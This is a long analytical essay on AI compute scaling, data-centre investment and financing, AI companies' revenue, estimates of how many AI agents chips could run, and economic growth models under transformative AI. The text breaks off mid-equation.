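Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found little public evidence that scaling laws for loss were breaking down. Compute predicts useful skills less reliably than it predicts loss, and across many models, training compute explained only about 45% of the variation in GPQA scores. A skill on which every model still scores no better than chance is especially hard to forecast, because there is no trend to extend. The report does not predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task.

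Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an index of capability. The top score rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. With training compute growing fivefold a year, each tenfold increase corresponded to about 9 points at the first rate and 20 at the second. So the logarithmic rule can hold for a while, but the gain from each tenfold increase depends on the method. As Ord argued, a tenfold increase may also yield less in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

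### When more spending pays off

Suppose that intelligence is ln R, where R is resources, and that value grows exponentially with intelligence at some rate a. Then:

value = e^(a × ln R) = R^a

The logarithm and the exponential cancel out, leaving value proportional to resources raised to the power a. With ten times the resources, value rises 3.2-fold if a is 0.5, tenfold if a is 1 and 32-fold if a is 1.5. Returns to spending increase only if a is above 1, so exponential value alone doesn't guarantee increasing returns.

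Altman's claim is stronger, since "super-exponential" means that value grows faster than R^a for any fixed a, where R is resources. One such formula is value = e^(b × (ln R)²). A 1% rise in resources then raises value by about 2b × ln R per cent, which grows with R. Returns would eventually increase, but possibly only at a scale that nobody can afford. Altman's essay gives no data on this.

Investment can also keep growing when returns diminish. If a is 0.5, for example, value is k × √R and profit is highest at R = k²/4. Anything that doubles k, such as better algorithms or new customers, quadruples the most profitable level of spending. So Altman's conclusion could be right even if his third observation is wrong.

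The most relevant evidence on *a* is how fast AI companies' revenue grows compared with their resources. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast each company's revenue had grown since it reached $1 billion a year, and Anthropic's slower growth since July 2025. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of resource growth gives a rough value of *a*. The last column accounts for chips that deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year.

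| Company and period | Yearly revenue growth | a, with resources in dollars | a, with resources in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since $1 billion | 10-fold | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, since July 2025 | 7-fold | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, since $1 billion | 3.4-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but they probably overstate a, which could easily be below 1. Algorithms improved and customers learned to use agents over the same years, and this method attributes all the resulting revenue to compute. Some compute spending is also a result of sales, since a company with more customers has to run more inference. Revenue is an imperfect measure of social value, because it leaves out what customers gain beyond the price.

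### Why training can't outgrow chip supply for long

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026, has faster growth rates than the 2025 report used.

| Growth per year | 2025 report | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier models | 4- to 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.49-fold |
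| Supply of computing power | 2.3-fold (installed) | 2.5-fold (sold each quarter) |

Training compute is roughly the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, which together imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute. This is within Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold. The agreement is partly luck, because the chip trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. Most of the growth still clearly comes from spending, since better chips alone would take four years to deliver a fivefold increase.

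Training can grow faster than chip supply only by using a larger share of the chips. The 2025 report estimated that one frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it lasted. With training growing fivefold a year and supply growing 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% after five years.

The real ceiling is much lower, because several companies are training models and they also need chips to serve customers. A developer also has good reason to split its compute fairly evenly between training and inference, since a better-trained model needs less inference for the same quality. In Epoch's example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 of each.

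Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share grows to about 80% within five years.

From then on, they could quadruple their compute only if the whole industry did too. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current world output. Josh You, who wrote the analysis, doesn't expect progress to stop when this growth ends. Chips would keep improving, and even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

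### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The table shows the largest run that each physical limit would allow, with chips counted as Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
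| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in computation | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because many training calculations must happen in sequence, so adding chips eventually stops saving time. Epoch expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 megawatts. The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch assumed that chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would halve the energy needed again, and that the run would last three times as long. It would therefore need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, when all US data centres were using about 20. According to the 2025 report, training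 runs probably won't get much longer, and the requirement is about 10 gigawatts.

The 2025 report also projects that developers will use up the stock of public human text before 2030. They could then train on images and video, or on synthetic data, which models generate. Synthetic data works best where software can check the answers, as in maths and programming, and nobody knows how much it helps in other fields.

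The forecast has held up so far, though there is little direct evidence. The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From there, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold. On the faster trend, the largest run should already be above 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no known run comes close. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the cause could be secrecy or a slowdown.

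The hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it could do 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 10 million H100 equivalents for 300 days, even with faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The next big step may take longer than this trend implies. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, but if the trend continued, the largest data centre would have about 6 million by then.

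Some data centre construction is already behind schedule. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so one due to open in 2028 must already be under construction. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at the end of 2025. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

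Chips are scarce as well. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says customers were still asking for more. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components, and the research firm Gartner doesn't expect high memory prices to ease much before late 2027.

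Politics could slow construction further. After Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, some investors feared tighter rules on data centres, but Goldman Sachs saw only a limited risk to AI investment, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*. Even if total spending holds up, a company that loses a site and builds elsewhere may be delayed by a year or more, and compute may then grow more slowly than Epoch's forecast assumes. Developers may also delay training for safety reasons.

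### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The table compares each company's plan with its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex. The cash flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats figures from the Financial Times.

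| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

In June, Epoch AI calculated that capex at these four companies and Oracle was growing 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that it had already done so in the second. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that by the latest quarter, the five were spending $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. They remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime, but to keep building at this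 rate they now have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

Forecasters expect spending to keep rising, though perhaps not for long. The Swiss bank UBS predicts AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies alone to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). JPMorgan estimates AI and data-centre spending by 2030 at $5.5 trillion, $4.1 trillion of it from debt, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026).

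Companies can't easily cancel much of this spending. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and has another $152 billion in obligations, including leases that haven't started, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. Oracle expects its capex to peak by its 2028 financial year.

### Revenue, losses and borrowed chips

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, which means much of the return on these data centres depends on the two companies' sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales scaled up to a year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February.

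Anthropic and OpenAI have both had very large costs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion for that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Its position has since improved. Compute and infrastructure cost it nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, which is less than its annualised revenue in May. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, twice its annualised revenue in February. If revenue had stayed at that rate, OpenAI would have lost at least $25 billion over the year, so its actual loss depends on how fast revenue grew.

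Companies in this position can't pay for data centres out of profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines how Anthropic got access to them anyway. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan. Lenders had agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

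About $34.5 billion of the debt is for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if it stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders fall into three groups:

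| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic rents the space from Fluidstack, a cloud company, which rents it from the owners. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that promise, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest.

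Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The deals show that a fast-growing AI company can obtain tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment without the cash to buy it. But only 13% of the chip debt relies on Anthropic and the chips alone, and those lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 group. Part of that gap compensates them for being repaid last. If Broadcom's guarantee accounted for the whole gap, it would save $660 million a year in interest on the A2 debt.

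These guarantees would be least reliable if demand for AI collapsed, because Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to pay Anthropic's lenders. Second-hand chips would also fetch little. The exposure is growing, and Forkast, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion by August. In November, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of chip spending in 2030, partly because of tighter financing and slower growth in AI developers' sales. The Information already describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck.

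### The revenue that $1 trillion of data centres needs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. It converts the upfront cost into a yearly charge that repays investors with a normal return over the life of the equipment, which brings the total to $8.5 billion a year including running costs. The rate used for this conversion implies that servers last roughly five to six years. The total would be about $13 billion a year if they lasted three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

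At $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for about 26 gigawatts. The margin in the table is the share of revenue that AI companies renting this capacity have left for staff, research and profit after paying for compute.

| Life of servers | Yearly cost of $1 trillion of data centres | Revenue needed at a 25% margin | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $342 billion | $456 billion | $684 billion |
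| 5–6 years | $224 billion | $298 billion | $447 billion |
| 7 years | $184 billion | $246 billion | $368 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rate in May and OpenAI's in February add up to about $72 billion a year. The revenue required in the middle row is four to six times as much, and that covers only $1 trillion of building. UBS's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 add up to $3.9 trillion, which would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year at a 50% margin. Estrada (2026), in *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?*, reports a similar estimate from Boston Consulting Group, which expects companies to cover $1.8 trillion a year by 2030.

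The table overstates what AI developers need to earn, because some of the capacity pays for itself in other ways. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch's rough guess is that only half of that third goes to their frontier AI work.

How long the servers stay useful matters as much as the margin. Dubach warns in *AI Capex Arms Race* that rapidly falling inference costs could make existing chips worthless sooner than their owners assume. This conflates two causes of cheaper AI, better chips and better algorithms. Better algorithms also let old chips produce more, so they don't make those chips obsolete.

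Better hardware reduces what older chips can earn. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and rents fall accordingly, a chip earns only 20% as much in its fifth year as in its first. To recover the chip's price over five years, its owner would then have to recover 38% of it in the first year, before interest, rather than 20% each year. Rents for AI chips rose in 2026, which extends the useful life of old chips, but a glut would shorten it.

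### Investors' case and the bubble case

UBS thinks the spending can continue because cloud companies are selling what they build. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% over the year to the third quarter, Oracle's cloud revenue 62% and Microsoft's Azure 48%. UBS estimates that five large companies account for 80% of AI capital spending. It expects some specialist "neocloud" firms, which borrow heavily to rent out chips, to merge or delay projects, but these firms account for only 8% of the spending, so UBS doesn't expect them to bring down the whole industry.

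Customers' plans support this view. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. But both findings predate most of the price war, and spending by Ramp's customers barely grew for two months after it.

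Gartner warned in October that if investment continued at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could lose value on its owners' books by 2030, because businesses and consumers wouldn't pay enough to make all of it profitable. It also expects over 80% of neocloud companies to lose their independence by then, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*.

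Many investors have become cautious too. The four biggest spenders together lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

Dubach cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that AI needs $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify current spending, compared with actual sales of $50–100 billion. This gap could exist without a bubble, because companies have to build data centres before they can sell the output. If sales tripled every year, as Epoch's 2025 report assumed for AI developers, $100 billion would become $600 billion in about 20 months. The danger is that growth slows while the required revenue keeps rising. UBS says it would reconsider if developers' sales slowed meaningfully,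 if cloud companies had unused capacity, or if cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use. SemiAnalysis's lower forecast suggests that sales growth has already begun to slow.

Epoch's 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could still be possible if investment slowed. UBS's figures imply that spending grows 40% in 2027 and only 7% in 2028. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, purchases of computing power would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, down from 2.5-fold now. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, after the world's stock tripled in a year. On UBS's path, the total would pass 200 million by the end of 2028, unless high memory prices meant that each dollar bought less. The run would need 10 million, less than 5% of that total. It therefore doesn't require spending to keep growing at today's rate, although fivefold growth in training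 compute through the 2030s would. Concentrating the chips and several gigawatts of power in a few linked sites would still be hard.

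## Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei expects data centres on this scale to do the work of millions of skilled people, which would repay the investment. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

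Amodei's main prediction is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That is a tenfold speed-up, far less than the number and speed of the copies might suggest. He asks how much output rises with more intelligence, as economists do for one more worker or acre, and names five things that can limit the returns.

| Limit | Amodei's examples |
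|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and people take time to reply |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few experiments to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, very far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, clinical trials, public fear of nuclear power |
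| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors |

Amodei thinks some of these limits loosen over time, because a clever researcher can learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, since too many experiments would have to work the first time.

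Amodei repeated the claim several times in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He described the country as dangerous as well as promising, and Fortune (2026) reports his view that it might be the most serious national security threat in a century. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for another year or two.

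Amodei is more confident in his longer forecast. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of getting his country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, according to the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's spending doesn't fully match this optimism. The stated reason is that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by buying too much computing power too early.

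### How to count AI workers

The number of copies a data centre can run follows from the rule that each token takes two FLOP per active parameter:

workers = usable computing speed ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per worker)

A data centre with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, about the size of Colossus 2, can do 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, at roughly 10¹⁵ per chip. Chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that only 10% of that speed is usable. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the data centre can produce 750 million tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test of how many agents a system can serve at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second each, speeds taken from services now on the market. At 60 tokens a second each, the data centre can run 12.5 million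 agents.

All of these inputs are uncertain. In a 2025 estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that 5% to 30% of computing speed was usable and that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time, and then all three together.

| Assumption | Range | Fewest workers | Most workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable share of computing speed | 5% to 30% | 6.3 million | 37.5 million |
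| Active parameters | 300 to 50 billion | 4.2 million | 25 million |
| Tokens per second per worker | 180 to 20 | 4.2 million | 37.5 million |
| All three | | 0.7 million | 225 million |

So "millions" is a reasonable guess for one very large data centre, but the extremes are more than 300-fold apart.

The same computing power could also run fewer workers at a higher speed. Epoch assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second, so the workers in the example think about seven times as fast as a person. At ten times human speed there would be about nine million of them, and at 100 times about 900,000. In practice the faster service would support even fewer, because it requires smaller batches, which use the chip less efficiently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run a million copies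 at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. That is about 670 million tokens a second, close to the output in the example, though it uses only 6% of that company's computing power.

The formula counts only arithmetic, but an agent with a long history also needs a lot of fast memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses an index that includes memory. The index assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of stored context, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do the work of eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than in raw arithmetic. Two data centres with the same number of "H100 equivalents" can therefore run very different numbers of agents. However, when Epoch checked the index with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

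Estimates of how many human workers AI could match depend at least as much on how a worker is defined as on the hardware. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives 100,000. The METR-based estimate is the most useful because it counts the tokens needed to finish a job, but it applies only to jobs the model can do.

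01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's compute could support 6.8 million digital workers, assuming each produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. Epoch's earlier estimate was almost the same, but for OpenAI alone.

### More agents than American workers

In October 2026, Epoch AI made a new estimate of how many AI agents could run at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started with projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part of an AI chip. They calculated how many GB300-class chips this memory could supply and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is 33 to 171 million agents using today's best models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

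Li and Bye equate these agents with 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because agents can work all 168 hours of the week. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people working full time.

These figures are upper limits on what customers could hire, because they are calculated as if every chip ran agents. Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the 140 to 700 million full-time equivalents would fall to between 28 and 140 million, and the American total is well within that range.

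Li and Bye leave open whether there would be work for the agents. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Selling that 20% of capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand far exceeds the current trend, many of the agents would have nothing to do.

Duane McMullen, a commenter on the article, objects that prices won't stay where they are, since they have been halving every quarter. But sellers still earn as much as before if customers hire enough extra agents to offset the lower price, as they roughly did in the autumn of 2026.

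Some work is already moving to AI. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now did tasks they used to give to a coworker or contractor.

### Proofs and clinical trials

Mathematics is the best test of what a datacenter full of geniuses could do with thought alone. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Other proofs have followed quickly, some from Google.

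Of Amodei's five limits, only intrinsic complexity constrains mathematical proof much. A proof needs no laboratory, new data or volunteers, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Checking the proof by computer also replaces much of the slow work of human referees. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute to work at the level of a great mathematician, which many people doubted when Amodei wrote his essay. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do in fields where researchers have to wait for experiments.

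In medicine, a new drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients. Much of that time goes on trials, and more thinking can't reveal in a month whether a pill prevents heart attacks over five years. If AI made research 100 times faster, a drug that needed four years of research and eight years of testing would still take just over eight years.

Amodei anticipated this objection. He argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. This is statistically sound. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (size of effect)², so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. The Covid-19 vaccines went from design to emergency use in under a year, but they were very effective and the disease was spreading fast, so the results came within months. Researchers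 testing a drug to prevent dementia would have to wait for participants to age.

Better drug candidates could speed up medical progress without shortening individual trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs. Doubling the number of trials as well would produce ten times as many. Amodei's tenfold rate is therefore possible in principle, but the first results would arrive only after a full round of trials, and hospitals would have to find twice as many patients and staff.

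Even in research that doesn't involve patients, 50 million geniuses might struggle to coordinate. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress may depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide up a problem and combine their results. Some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are. The growth models in the next section formalize these bottlenecks.

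### Why agents seem to take Sundays off

Li and Bye reach their largest numbers by assuming that agents work around the clock. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence of this among Ramp's business customers. He reasoned that if agents were working without people, token use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and the weekend share would be rising. Instead, Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

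Agents running around the clock would use 14.3% of their weekly tokens each day, but Sundays account for only 6.3% of all tokens. Even if people used no AI on Sundays, such agents could account for at most 44% of the weekly total (6.3 ÷ 14.3). If people did 4% of their own weekly use on Sundays, the agents' share would be about 22%. The data is therefore consistent with a good deal of continuous work, but not with a workforce made up mostly of agents running nonstop.

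Total use very probably rose by more than 56% over the period, which would mean that Sunday use grew even though its share fell. The share may also have fallen because early users included more start-ups whose staff work weekends, and ordinary companies joined later.

The harder problem is that autonomous work can follow office hours. One commenter, Foundation's Edge, points out that an agent answering customers' messages alone would still be busiest from Monday to Friday, because that is when the messages arrive. Measuring how much work is autonomous would require records of who started each session and who acted on the result. Another commenter, State of Play, cites AT&T, which runs nearly 500 agent workflows. Each began under human oversight and gets more freedom only when its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. Companies could therefore run many more agents for a long time before many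 of them work alone.

The reason weekends are quiet hardly matters for Epoch's estimate, though. An agent that has work for only 40 hours a week does one full-time job rather than four, so 33 to 171 million agents would equal the same number of full-time workers, before allowing for the chips that do other things.

### Who gets to use the geniuses

In *Three Observations*, Altman described a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a good deal of AI, a strange-sounding idea that he said OpenAI was open to. He gave no amount, but the earlier example allows a rough estimate. At 500 tokens a second each, the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could produce 10 billion tokens a second. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about 105,000 tokens per person per day, a little under half of what Epoch counts as a working day of human thought. Using every chip this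 way would leave none for training or for businesses.

A budget could consist of either a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of computing power. If a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper every year, the fixed number of tokens is worth a tenth as much a year later, while the fixed share of computing power produces ten times as many tokens. Either kind of budget would be worth most to people who already know what to ask AI for. Cash and ownership schemes, which a later section covers, let recipients decide how to use what they receive.

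For now, access depends mostly on what people and companies pay. In the earlier billing example, an average agent session cost $6.09. At that price, the $10,200 per employee that the top 1% of firms on Ramp spend each month would buy nearly 1,700 sessions. Firms in the top 10% spend $801, enough for about 130 sessions, and the median firm spends $16.32, enough for fewer than three. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year. Many of the firms that spend the least could afford more but haven't found a use for it, so the gap reflects differences in demand as well as access.

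Sellers also ration use directly, usually by limiting how many tokens a customer can use and setting higher limits on more expensive plans (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These limits persist even though the world's AI computing capacity has grown an estimated 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). When chips are short, a subscriber on a cheap plan can run out of access long before a business that pays by the token.

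Governments can block access to a model entirely. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, the US government briefly blocked the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market. Once it was available, its price deterred most businesses. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company.

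## Models in which AGI makes growth explode

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the rate for long. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years. The usual threshold for explosive growth is a 30% annual rise in world output, which would double it every 2.6 years. Economists have built models to work out what AI would have to do to raise growth that much.

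In some of these models, the growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite on a definite date, which economists call a singularity. Since output can't actually be infinite, something the model leaves out would have to stop the acceleration.

### When labour can be built

An economy today can build more machines but not more workers. A common formula is output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is technology. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Each round of investment therefore adds less than the one before, and lasting growth in income per person has to come from better technology.

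Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, examines what changes when machines can do every job. In the simplest version, output is A × K + B × L, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Doubling the machines nearly doubles output, and part of that output buys more machines. Suppose each machine produces output equal to its own cost every year, the economy reinvests 40% of its output, and 10% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year. If each machine produces only half its own cost, the stock grows by 10%. Neither case requires new inventions, and if the machines also keep improving, growth speeds up.

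Land and minerals would slow this down because nobody can make more of them. If machines can partly make up for scarce land, long-run growth in output equals the growth of technology divided by the share of income earned by inputs in fixed supply. Labour and land together now earn about two-thirds of income. After full automation, only land would be in fixed supply, and it would earn perhaps 5%. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year and stay there. If machines couldn't make up for land at all, growth would eventually stop, but Trammell and Korinek think that limit is a long way off. People use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight.

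Trammell and Korinek consider automated production a more dependable route to fast growth than automated research, while AI companies put more emphasis on research. Amodei's geniuses can do whatever a person can do through a computer, but an economy that builds its own workers also needs robots to mine, weld and pour concrete.

### The idea equation

AI could also speed up growth by producing ideas. Growth economists describe research with this equation:

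yearly increase in A = δ × A^φ × S^λ

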